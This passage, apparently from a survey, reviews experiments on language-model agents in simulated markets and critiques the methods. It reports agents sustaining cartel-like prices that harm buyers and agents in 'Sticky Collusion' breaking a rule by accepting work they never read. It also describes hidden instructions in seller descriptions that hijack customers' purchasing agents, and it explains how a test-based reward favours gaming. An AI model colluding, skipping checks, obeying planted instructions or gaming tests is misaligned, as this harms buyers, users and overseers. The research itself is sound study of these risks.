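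The experiment tested two prompts, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. The "profit prompt" told the agent not to undermine profitability. The "sales prompt" encouraged risky experiments and told the agent that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Agents with the sales prompt charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods. Agents with the profit prompt charged significantly more, sometimes more than the cartel price, and earned close to cartel profits.

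The sales prompt gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials. Adding an instruction to prefer early profit to later profit should make a cartel harder to sustain, but it left the average price at 1.69 over 12 runs. When the two firms used different prompts, the firm with the sales prompt charged less and earned more, although firms earned more when both used the other prompt than when both used the sales prompt.

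In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 (a price index of about 0.70) and the average profit was 27.2 (a profit index of 0.43). Each firm would have earned 32.5 if both had always charged 1.79, so prices must have differed a lot between firms, runs or periods. The average price therefore makes the agents look better coordinated than they were.

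Fish and colleagues also looked for the agents' reasons. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers restarted each run from an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a warning against price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, the agent charged 0.039 more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both interventions erased the agent's other notes, so the opposite effects must come from the new sentences. But 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash price and the cartel price, so a single warning explains little of the elevated prices.

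Agents also tended to charge less after their rival had charged less, which Fish and colleagues considered consistent with rewards and punishments. With the profit prompt, a cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period. But a firm that maximises only its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. In the earlier linear example, its best reply falls by a quarter of any cut, so a positive correlation alone is not evidence of punishment.

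### Rivals that differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices persist when the competing agents are less alike. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model. The prompt gave δ, the weight on next period's profit, as 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. Each condition had 10 runs. A run ended once the firms' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

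| Pair of agents | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's past prices, the other does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
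| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | about 0% |

The pairs with a Q-learning agent never met the 5% criterion, so their figures show the lower of the two prices in the last period. The pair with models of different sizes reached almost the same price as two equal models but took more than twice as long. The larger model kept its price high and the smaller one followed.

Keppo and colleagues had used a repeated-game model to predict the effect of unequal data. Suppose that, in the linear market where firms charge only 4 or 6, a firm notices its rival's price cut with probability ρ. Permanent punishment then sustains the cartel if the rival's δ is at least 1/(1 + ρ). The required δ is 0.50 if the firm always notices a cut and 0.67 if it notices half of them. If the firm never notices, permanent punishment can't sustain the cartel, however patient the rival is.

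The patient-myopic pairs could have reached their prices without forming a cartel. If the myopic agent always chose the best reply to the patient agent's last price, the patient agent would earn the most by charging about 1.64, and the myopic agent would reply with about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the two charged 1.65 and 1.60. The patient agent may have gained by leading its rival to a higher price, much as an operator does in strategic delegation, without either agent threatening the other.

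Adding a third patient agent raised the average price from 1.80 to 2.00, the cartel price for three firms with this demand formula. The average fell to 1.63 with four sellers and 1.51 with five. The Nash price also falls as firms enter, to 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so prices were 23% above the Nash level with four sellers and 15% above it with five. Keppo and colleagues instead compare all these prices with 1.47, the Nash price for two firms, which makes the five-seller price appear only 3% above the competitive level.

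Keppo and colleagues treat high prices that stay close together as collusion. They argue that high prices harm buyers whatever the agents' reasoning, and that nobody can reliably inspect that reasoning. This definition is enough to measure the harm in a given simulation, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what would happen if an operator changed its agent.

### Identical products

When products are identical, all buyers go to the cheaper firm, and the Nash price is close to cost. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, first tested how standard learning algorithms behave in such a market. They paired each of seven algorithms with every other and with a copy of itself, and ran each pairing ten times for 10 million periods per run. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended with prices near cost. Two copies of UCB,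 which favours actions it has rarely tried, kept prices near the ceiling.

The algorithms also learned at very different speeds. Some used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned, and when two of these competed, their prices settled near cost within 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 periods to settle.

Language models can take advantage of algorithms that learn slowly. They earned more than algorithms that were still exploring, but lost most of this advantage against algorithms that calculated what other prices would have earned.

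The prices that two competing language models set depended on how the researchers had set up the agents. In one setup, each agent saw the raw list of past prices, including its rival's, and named one price every period, as in the GPT-4 experiment. Two such agents sustained high prices even though their products were identical. In the other setup, each agent saw a summary of its own past profits. Every 25 periods, it gave a probability for charging each possible price, and software drew the actual prices from those probabilities. These agents moved towards the competitive price.

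These setups differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a raw list makes it easy to recognise and keep a shared high price, while a failed high price in the second setup shifts probability towards lower ones. They were able to explain the second kind of agent's behaviour with a short search rule that requires no theory of the agent's rival. The rule keeps most of its previous probabilities, favours prices that were recently profitable and tries only a few higher ones.

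When an agent with raw price histories competed with one that gave probabilities and could not see its rival's prices, their prices sometimes never settled. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned to charge less. The first then occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It can keep both firms' prices above cost, and a model that solves only for constant equilibrium prices would miss it.

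### Quantities and investment

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models, including GPT-4, decide how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering production costs. The agents saw their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formulas behind them. When they competed against each other, they produced less than the Nash quantity, which pushed the price up. The highest prices were 200% above the Nash level according to the paper's abstract, but 200% of that level according to its list of findings, so the peak was either three times or twice the Nash price.

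Deshpande and Jacobson doubt that the agents simply failed to optimise. The same agents did well against firms that always produced the Nash quantity and firms that always chose a best reply. Their investment decisions, which affect only their own costs, were close to optimal. In markets with firms of different sizes, small firms produced about the Nash quantity or more, while medium and large firms produced less, so the models had no general tendency to produce little.

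This argument is suggestive, but the comparison is biased in its favour because an agent can find a good quantity more easily against a firm with a fixed rule than against another agent that is also changing its behaviour. Because of this difficulty, Q-learning agents can drift to high prices together without any threat of punishment. The experiment would have had to force an increase in one agent's output to show whether its rivals punish such increases.

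Prices returned to the Nash level when Deshpande and Jacobson made only the largest firms choose best replies. The earlier two-firm market shows how this works. If one agent produces the cartel quantity of 6 and the other firm chooses its best reply, that firm produces 7.5 and the agent's profit falls from 36 to 33. The agent can raise its profit to 33.8 by producing about 7.1, and further adjustments lead to the Nash quantity of 7.2. A best-reply firm undoes a cartel and a shared mistake in the same way, so the return to Nash prices doesn't show which of the two had kept prices away from that level.

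### Behaviour that outlasts its cause

An operator that discovers collusion might remove the incentive for it or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both remedies, though not in a market. A trial with a price duopoly could not test them, because new agents had no competitive behaviour to revert to.

Two agents each checked a piece of code for bugs and then accepted or rejected the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept only after seeing the partner's complete log, which was always too long to send. Agents were rewarded for correct verdicts, and accepting usually earned the reward. Once a pair had broken this rule twice by accepting each other's work, Cahyono saved the pair's history and resumed it under different conditions. The experiment covered three models, 45 histories and 1,325 runs.

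| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both still accept after a notice that rewards have ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Same, after losing their memory and the reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remaining agent accepts a new partner's work, no reward | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| New partner accepts, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the reward continued, new partners also learned to accept, and with two of the three models they did so faster than two new agents did together. When Cahyono made the channel large enough for complete logs, the agents read them and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

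This is very different from Q-learning, where agents at first lost most of their extra profit when they met new partners. But accepting was usually profitable whatever the partner did, so the behaviour never depended on a threat. It resembles a habit recorded in the agents' memory more than a cartel. An operator can easily remedy it by erasing that memory, but the agents then perform worse. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 agents with no competitors found the best price in all 12 runs with their notes, but in only 6 of 12 without them.

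### A test of enforcement

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, applied the same idea of resuming a saved history to the definition of a cartel. Their audit works as follows:

1. Pause a running market and copy it, including the agents' histories and notes and the random numbers they will use in later periods.
2. In the copy, force one firm to cut its price for a single period, usually by 10%.
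3. Let both markets continue and compare the rival's prices.
4. Compare the profits of the firm that cut its price with its profits in the original market.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 in the original market, and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the copy's next period but 1.81 in the original's, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1. Because the two markets share their random numbers, the difference in the rival's price comes from the cut. The match between markets is imperfect, though. Without a forced cut, copies gave the same answers in 94–98% of calls on the researchers' own servers but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's service, so the OpenAI results are noisier.

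A firm that only maximises its current profit would also respond to a price cut, by between 0.29 and 0.44 depending on the prices and the cut. Tran and Yu therefore call a response enforcement only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it.

Three further checks guard against misreadings. The first uses agents that care only about the current period or have no rival, so their high prices cannot come from a threat of punishment. The second changes the currency unit, which should not affect an equilibrium. The third tests whether the audit detects agents known to punish price cuts. Q-learning agents responded to a price cut by 1.3 times its size, and the cut lost money. Language models instructed to punish price cuts also responded strongly.

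### The same profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B. The method runs sessions in groups of eight and makes choices more likely if they earned more than the group's average. Before training, the model charged about 7.40, far above the cartel price, and did not respond to its rival.

One set of agents trained against a rival that always copied the agent's last price. Because the rival matched any price cut, these agents learned to keep prices high. Another set trained against a cheating rival, which undercut the cartel price by 10–25% in about half of all periods. These agents learned to match the cuts.

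Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself. Whether trained against the copying rival or the cheating rival, the pairs typically charged 2.00, twice their cost and slightly above the cartel price, and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. When the audit forced one firm in a pair trained against the copying rival to cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the cut raised the first firm's profit by 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. These agents had learned to avoid price cuts that a rival would punish, but had not learned to punish a rival's cuts themselves. In the main example of a pair trained against the cheating rival, the other firm matched the cut in full, which reduced the first firm's profit by 0.18 of a period's Nash profit.

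Only four of nine training runs against the cheating rival produced agents that enforce high prices, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could be from 14% to 79%. In two of the other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. The result also depends on the size of the price cut, since a cut of about 16% lost money in seven of the nine runs.

This calculation shows why 10% is close to the limit. Suppose a firm cuts its price from 2.00 for one period and then restores it. Its rival matches the cut one period later and then also returns to 2.00. The firm gives the next period's profit a weight of 0.95.

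| Cut from 2.00 to | Gain in the first period | Loss in the next period | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 (5%) | 5.1 | 4.7 | +0.7 |
| 1.80 (10%) | 8.8 | 9.7 | −0.4 |
| 1.60 (20%) | 9.4 | 19.0 | −8.6 |

Tran and Yu found the same pattern in one of their tests, where price cuts of up to 5% were profitable but cuts of 20% lost money. The agents are therefore not in equilibrium, because either firm could gain by cutting its price slightly. They punish cheating as a by-product of learning to match a rival's price cut.

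The agents would have done better in training if they had responded to cheating more harshly, with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's price. This would have stopped the cheating for ten periods. No language model learned this price war on its own. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cheat, too rarely for the training method to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu made the agents use it in one reply in ten, the agents learned it in all four runs, but in three of those runs they used it only in situations like those in training. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, though with 30 times as much experience.

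### Fixed rules and the currency unit

Agents that trained only against copies of themselves learned to charge their cost plus half a unit. With a cost of 1, they charge 1.50 and the price index is 0.06, which looks like near-perfect competition. If the same market uses a currency worth a tenth as much, the cost is 10, the Nash price is 14.7 and the cartel price is 19.2. The agents then charge 10.50, the index falls to −0.94, and each firm earns about 11% of the Nash profit. The rule fit the units used in training only by chance, and in both cases it did not respond to the rival.

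The same problem affects models without special training. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, six of seven indices for open models in the pricing game changed. For Qwen3-8B, the price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98, so an experimenter using only the second unit would have reported that the model priced almost exactly as a cartel would.

Tran and Yu found a more extreme case in a second market, where traders privately learn what an asset is worth and decide how much to order. Large orders move the price against the trader, so a cartel orders less than competitors would. The best order grows in proportion to other traders' random orders, which hide the informed orders. Qwen3-8B traded in nearly the same way whether there were few random orders or many, but its collusion index was −5.1 with few and 1.4 with many.

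A pricing agent can punish price cuts without reliably reaching cartel-like prices. Of nine agents given only a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm maximising current profit would have matched only 37% of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level.

The audit also casts doubt on two other kinds of evidence. Fish and colleagues had considered a positive link between an agent's price and its rival's last price consistent with punishment. But a version of the open model gpt-oss-20b whose objective covered only the current period still tended to set higher prices when its rival's last price was higher. Open models also mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but did not retaliate. Fish and colleagues had shown that such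 words can influence a price, but Tran and Yu's results show that they do not reliably predict how an agent will treat a rival that cheats.

### When an equilibrium model fits the prices

A researcher who saw two firms charging 2.00 could explain the price with a repeated-game model, in which the threat of a permanent return to the Nash price sustains 2.00 whenever δ is at least 0.49. This model fits the prices of both kinds of trained pair equally well, but for the agents trained against the copying rival, it is correct only about the price.

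The model would wrongly predict that a price cut starts a price war. An operator could replace one of those agents with one that charges 1.69 and earn 43.7 per period instead of 33.3 for as long as the rival kept ignoring the cut. The model would also predict that a change of currency has no effect, which is false for any agent with a fixed markup. An outcome index has the same weakness, because strategy, habit and error can all produce the same number. Simulations of AI firms that match only observed prices therefore cannot reliably predict what happens when an operator changes its agent or a regulator changes the rules.

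The remedy a competition authority needs depends on what keeps prices high. A better optimiser at one firm can bring prices down if rivals don't punish price cuts. If they do, the authority would have to weaken the punishment, for example by limiting what sellers can see of each other's prices.

### What the audit leaves open

The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a large firm would probably use, and were trained for at most a few hundred rounds. Larger models might discover price wars by themselves, although untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried them no more often than the small ones did, which is weak evidence against this. Tran and Yu tested only one commercial model, GPT-5.2, at a high level of reasoning in the pricing game. In two of its eight sessions, prices were still falling at the end, after 100 periods.

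The audit also forces only one-period price changes. An agent that punishes repeated cuts but tolerates a single one would seem harmless. Conversely, as with the earlier test for Q-learning agents, a pair of agents can pass even though some longer sequence of prices would be profitable.

Communication could also change the results. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader punished a deviation. Fish and colleagues point to simulated vending businesses in which language models did use messages to collude.

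Finally, the audit requires a market that the tester can copy. A competition authority cannot duplicate a real market, so it would need the firms' agents and a realistic replica to run them in. Otherwise, it would have to compare price cuts across similar real markets, which gives less precise results.

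## Simulated marketplaces in which the rules are varied

The pricing experiments mostly kept the rules of the market fixed and changed the agents. Other researchers have built marketplaces for language models and varied what participants can see, how they earn money or who enforces agreements. These experiments come closest to testing mechanism design on language models, although none of those described below uses a mechanism like Vickrey's auction, in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

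### Search and the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays. A purchase that meets the whole request is worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. For example, if a customer wants a dish that usually costs $11 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant brings a gain of $12, while buying it for $8 at one without outdoor seating brings a loss of $8.

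Bansal and colleagues compared the customers' total gain with what simple rules for choosing a business would have achieved. One rule picks at random among businesses that sell the right items, and another picks the cheapest of them. A better-informed rule picks at random among businesses that meet the whole request, and the best possible rule picks the cheapest of those.

All six commercial models beat the two rules that ignore amenities, even when the agents had to find businesses through an imperfect search engine. When the marketplace instead gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so most of their loss came from search.

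Longer lists of search results made customers worse off in the simulation, although in theory they cannot hurt a buyer, who can ignore the extra results. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

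Part of the explanation may be that agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in at least one case. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5.

The customer's gain does not depend on the time taken or the number of messages sent, so a rational agent would wait for every offer. If prices are equally likely to be anywhere between $8 and $12, the first of three offers costs $10 on average and the cheapest costs $9. Customers could lose more than this $1 if sellers respond by raising prices. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that if looking at another offer takes buyers even a little time or money, all sellers may end up charging the monopoly price. Agents that take the first offer behave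 like such buyers. The simulated businesses did not learn from past sales, so the experiment could not show whether they would raise their prices.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put invented awards and other false claims in their descriptions, or hidden instructions telling the customer's agent to choose them. Any seller can write "#1 rated" for free, so game theory predicts that buyers will ignore such claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much as predicted and resisted every tactic. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. These agents had no conflict of interest with their customers, who lost money because the agents made mistakes. A principal-agent model with a capable agent would not predict these losses.

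### Price competition until firms fail

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) studied sellers instead. Five firms sell an identical good to about 30 customers a day for a year. The good costs 1 per unit, and each firm starts with 500 in cash and pays 2 a day in overheads. Each customer looks at one, three or five firms chosen at random and buys from the cheapest. Karten and colleagues varied this number and how many firms they prompted to keep their price above cost whatever their rivals did. The table shows the share of firms that went bankrupt.

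| Firms each customer compares | Firms told to hold their price | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | None | 87% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | All 5 | Over 65% | Over 65% | Over 65% |

Karten and colleagues interpret the bankruptcies as a failure of the agents to regulate themselves, but standard theory explains some of them without such a failure. When every customer sees all five firms, only the cheapest sells anything, so a firm that keeps its price above cost can still go bankrupt if a rival undercuts it. To prevent this, the firms would all have to hold the same price.

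According to the paper's profit formula, each firm pays a tax of 5% of its cash in every period. A firm without sales would run out of money after about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Some of the bankruptcies may therefore be due more to the tax than to the agents' pricing.

The prices below cost that Karten and colleagues observed in the markets that collapsed are harder to explain with theory. A firm might accept losses to drive out its rivals and then raise its price, and the survivors did charge 3.4 times their cost with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.7 times with GPT-5.4. But the agents could not see how much cash their rivals had left, which makes such a deliberate plan less likely.

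Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to make firms hold their prices more reliably. As the model improved, the share of its untrained rivals that survived rose from 0% to 68%, and the average price settled near 2. The trained model ranked first of 20 on the paper's Economic Alignment Score, with 0.79 against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4.

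This score combines price stability, fraud detection, firm survival and profit, but leaves out what buyers pay. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each breaks even at a price of 1.33. Firms that all charge 2 would score well at their customers' expense, much like the high-priced pairs in the pricing duopolies, so a regulator could not use the score to tell a healthy market from a cartel.

### Reputation when new identities are free

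Karten and colleagues also built a used-car market with 12 seller accounts and 12 buyers, in which only sellers know a car's true quality. One dishonest seller controls up to nine of the accounts and advertises poor cars as better ones. Like false-name bidding in an auction, this works because extra identities cost nothing. Buyers see each account's reputation, the share of positive votes among its last ten. The dishonest seller replaces any account whose reputation falls below 0.3 with a new one that starts at 0.8.

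George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can destroy a market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars withdraw, which lowers the average further. The simulated market shrank as dishonest seller accounts were added, but it did not collapse. Purchases fell from about ten per round when there were three dishonest accounts to six per round when there were nine. Those nine accounts collected only 10–17% of all revenue, so buyers avoided most of the bad cars. With six dishonest accounts, a prompt telling buyers to check prices and reputations against the descriptions reduced those accounts' share of revenue by about 30%.

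A cleverer fraudulent seller could probably have done more harm. The seller would have gained by replacing its dishonest accounts earlier, because their reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 and a new account would have started at 0.8. But its replacement rule was fixed, so the experiment tests buyers against one fraud strategy, not against a seller's best response to the reputation system.

A lower starting reputation would make new accounts less useful to a fraudster. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when participants can change names freely, a market has to distrust newcomers, which also hurts honest newcomers. In *Diagon*, a simulated market for delegated work, newcomers start with no reputation. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a compromise in its simulated gig market, AI-Work, where newcomers start at the average reputation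 for their type of work.

Clients in AI-Work face adverse selection because they cannot observe a worker's skill. They rank bids by a formula that combines reputation and price:

score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget / price)^0.4.

A worker with a reputation of 0.6 has to ask for 65% of the budget to match a worker with a reputation of 0.8 who asks for all of it. Older jobs gradually count for less in a worker's reputation. In one version, the newest job makes up 13% of the reputation of a worker with a long record, so one bad job does limited and temporary damage.

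Reputation can also concentrate work, because software can do many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone gets the same and close to 1 if one participant gets nearly everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation. The agents in this test acted at random, so the concentration came from the rules, not their strategies.

The conference summary of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* nevertheless reports as a general finding that a few AI agents tend to capture most of the work. The experiment with language models does not support this. The most successful model got 15% of the work in a field of eight models and two fixed strategies. But each agent could win at most three of the 16 jobs on offer in each round, or 19%, so the experiment could not have shown one agent taking everything.

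### Visible prices and pay for performance

In each round of AI-Work, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Chiu and colleagues varied two rules: whether the previous round's winning prices were revealed, and whether agents earned a flat fee or an amount that depended on the quality of their work.

Revealing prices in the gig market lowered the average winning bid from 71% to 61% of the client's budget. Agents also trained less, as expected when skilled work pays less. But in Keppo and colleagues' pricing duopolies, prices were higher when both agents could see each other's past prices. Theory allows for both effects, because visible prices help bidders undercut each other and also help a cartel detect cheating. The gig market had more competitors, which may explain why prices fell there.

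Pay for performance raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the paper's scale. Chiu and colleagues repeated both comparisons with other scoring, reputation and learning rules, and the effects on prices and clients' benefit were always in the same direction as before. The effect on training was weaker and varied with the reputation system.

These results bear on the doubt about whether rewards can influence a language model that has finished training. The agents had no use for money, yet they responded to changes in how they could earn it. They also trained more during simulated recessions, when bidding earned them little. Agents whose prompt encouraged planning trained in 25% of rounds during a recession and 9% otherwise. A described reward can therefore work if an agent pursues earnings as its task, but it would give an operator little control over an agent pursuing something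 else.

The experiment provides less evidence about dominant strategies. AI-Work assigns jobs with David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's matching algorithm, in which one side makes proposals and the other holds on to the best ones it has received so far. Ranking honestly is a dominant strategy only for the side that proposes. In AI-Work the jobs propose, so an agent can sometimes gain by misstating which jobs it prefers. If agents proposed and could each take only one job, as applicants do in the clearinghouse for American doctors, researchers could test whether the agents recognise that honesty is their best strategy.

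### Paying for work after seeing it

In *Diagon*, 25 agents based on five models post real tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and bid to do each other's. The agent that posts a task chooses among sealed bids, inspects the finished work and then decides how much of the winning bid to pay, with a minimum of half. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

The main comparison is with agents that do their own tasks. Trade increased the value of the work, after subtracting computing costs, by 58% per completed task, as economists would expect when agents have different skills. Average wealth more than tripled, from $50.50 to $166, but this comparison is biased towards the market. According to the paper's formulas, agents that do their own tasks earn in proportion to the quality of the result, while those that outsource a task collect the full reward whatever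 the quality.

Once an agent has received the work, the most profitable choice in that trade is to pay the minimum, 50% of the winning bid. The agents mostly paid more than this. In three runs with 1,957 trades, they paid about 81% on average, and they paid more for better work.

| Quality score of the work | Number of trades | Average share of the bid paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 718 | 59% |
| 1–49% | 78 | 67% |
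| 50–99% | 358 | 87% |
| 100% | 803 | 98% |

A reputation for paying well could make this generosity profitable, because bidders can see how much an agent has paid before. Agents that paid a larger share ended up richer (a correlation of 0.44), and pairs of agents hired each other far more often than expected by chance. But agents may have paid well out of habit, since language models learn from people, who usually pay for good work. Researchers could separate these explanations by announcing the last round in advance. Reputation is worthless in that round, so agents that care only about money would pay 50%.

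*Diagon* interprets the correlation as evidence that the market gradually pushes out agents that pay unfairly. The market had little opportunity to do this, since there were at most four removals among 25 agents in 24 rounds. The correlation could also arise if models that judge work better are also better at everything else.

When agents could see which model their trading partners used, they traded much less with agents running different models from their own, and neither the quality of work nor wealth improved. Instructing agents to be honest or cooperative did not reliably reduce underpayment. Quality and wealth both fell sharply in a version where the market removed three agents every three rounds.

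The theory of repeated games, in which cooperation suffers when participants expect to leave soon, does not easily explain this last result. An average agent still had a 96% chance of surviving each round, down from 99%, and a δ of about 0.53 was enough to sustain a cartel in the pricing example. A more likely cause is that fast replacement filled the market with newcomers that had no reputation, or that the poorest agents faced a much higher risk than the average.

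### Mediators and enforcement

A marketplace can also provide formal institutions instead of leaving agents to find reliable partners. In a 2026 simulation, 18 agents, all based on DeepSeek-V3, specialised in different goods and traded within a limited network. Researchers compared eight conditions over 200 rounds while increasing the number of hostile agents, and mediation did best. They then repeatedly rewrote the hostile agents' prompts to find a stronger attack on mediation. The strongest attack reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but trade continued.

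The researchers consider mediation robust because honest agents still gained something under attack. This is a weak test, since a market that had lost 90% of its gains would also pass. They also optimised the attacks only against mediation, so nobody knows whether the other mechanisms would have done worse against attacks designed for them.

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that players can allow to act for them. Suppose the two firms in the linear pricing example can charge 4 or 6, or let a mediator choose. The mediator charges 6 for both if both hand over the decision, and 4 for a firm that does so alone. As with the code-reading programs, this sustains the cartel price even in a market that lasts one period. Handing over the decision is never worse than setting a price directly, because if the rival sets its own price, the mediator charges 4, which is the best reply. Such a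 mediator can harm buyers, who pay the cartel price.

Results from one model may not carry over to others. *CoopEval* (2026) is broader, covering six models, four one-shot dilemmas and four families of mechanisms, including mediation.

Where firms could form cartels, institutions need to prevent cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses a market with several products, in which firms compete in quantities and can collude by dividing the products between them. The usual index of concentration is the sum of squared market shares, which rises from 0.5 when two firms each supply half of a product to 1 when one of them withdraws. The experiment compares a market without governance, one where the agents' prompts forbid collusion, and one that enforces a published set of rules while the market runs. Firms divided the market less under enforcement than under either alternative.

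The published rules form a governance graph. In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain that such a graph defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost and how to record and review evidence. The aim is to make obeying the rules an agent's best response.

This agrees with the economics of punishment, because a ban in a prompt leaves the profits from collusion unchanged. In the earlier quantity example, producing the cartel quantity earns each firm 36 per period instead of 34.56, a gain of 1.44. An authority that detects a fifth of such cases has to set a fine above 7.20 to remove the incentive. But an enforcement system can also block forbidden actions directly, which does not depend on the agents pursuing profit. An operator therefore needs to know whether fines or blocking produced the improvement.

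### Selection by wealth

Wealth decides which agents remain both in *Diagon*, which removes poor agents, and among the competing sellers, which can go bankrupt. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses the same principle to organise agents that work together on a task. The agents bid for the right to act, gain or lose money, and can go bankrupt.

Eric Baum had built a system of this kind, called Hayek, in the 1990s. At each step, the highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and then takes its own action. The agent that completes the task collects the reward, and the payments between agents pass some of it back to those that took useful earlier steps. Suppose a task needs two steps and pays 10. One agent bids 5 for the first step, and another bids 8 for the second because it knows how to finish the task. The second agent pays 8 to the first and collects 10, so it gains 2. The first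 agent receives 8 after paying 5, so it gains 3.

The auction also keeps out unreliable agents. An agent that completes the second step only half the time collects 5 on average, so it will eventually go bankrupt if it keeps bidding more than 8 to win. If the system instead chose between the two finishing agents at random, the average reward would fall from 10 to 7.50.

The richest agents are the best at obtaining whatever the environment rewards, and no auction corrects a reward that leaves out what the operator wants. Suppose an agent earns 10 for passing a set of tests. An agent that writes a correct program at a cost of 4 can bid up to 6, while one that writes a program only to pass those particular tests, at a cost of 1, can bid up to 9 and wins every auction. In *Diagon*, agents that outsource tasks receive the full reward even for failed work, so selecting agents by wealth partly favours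 those that buy work cheaply.

### Models, prompts and numbers of runs

The choice of model can matter as much as the market's rules. In the price competition with three visible firms, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced bankruptcies from 87% to zero. Telling all five Gemini firms to hold their prices reduced bankruptcies to 7%. Model size did not predict the Economic Alignment Score. Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.18, while the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.57.

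Models can also earn similar amounts with different bidding strategies. In AI-Work, GPT-OSS-120B earned $727 by asking for 55% of the budget on the jobs it won and winning 93% of its bids. GPT-5 earned $703 by asking for 74% of the budget on the jobs it won and winning 59% of its bids. A simulation that used only one of these models would show very different prices depending on which one it used.

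Prompts also had large effects. Chiu and colleagues wrote a prompt that told agents to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. Agents using it won 14.3% of the work, compared with 9.7% for agents told only to reason step by step, although both used GPT-5. About half of this advantage remained when the prompt kept the same structure but gave no advice about the market. Because market shares always add up to 100%, agents with the better prompt gained share at the expense of others. An operator would therefore want the better prompt, but the experiment does not show that the market would work better if everyone used it.

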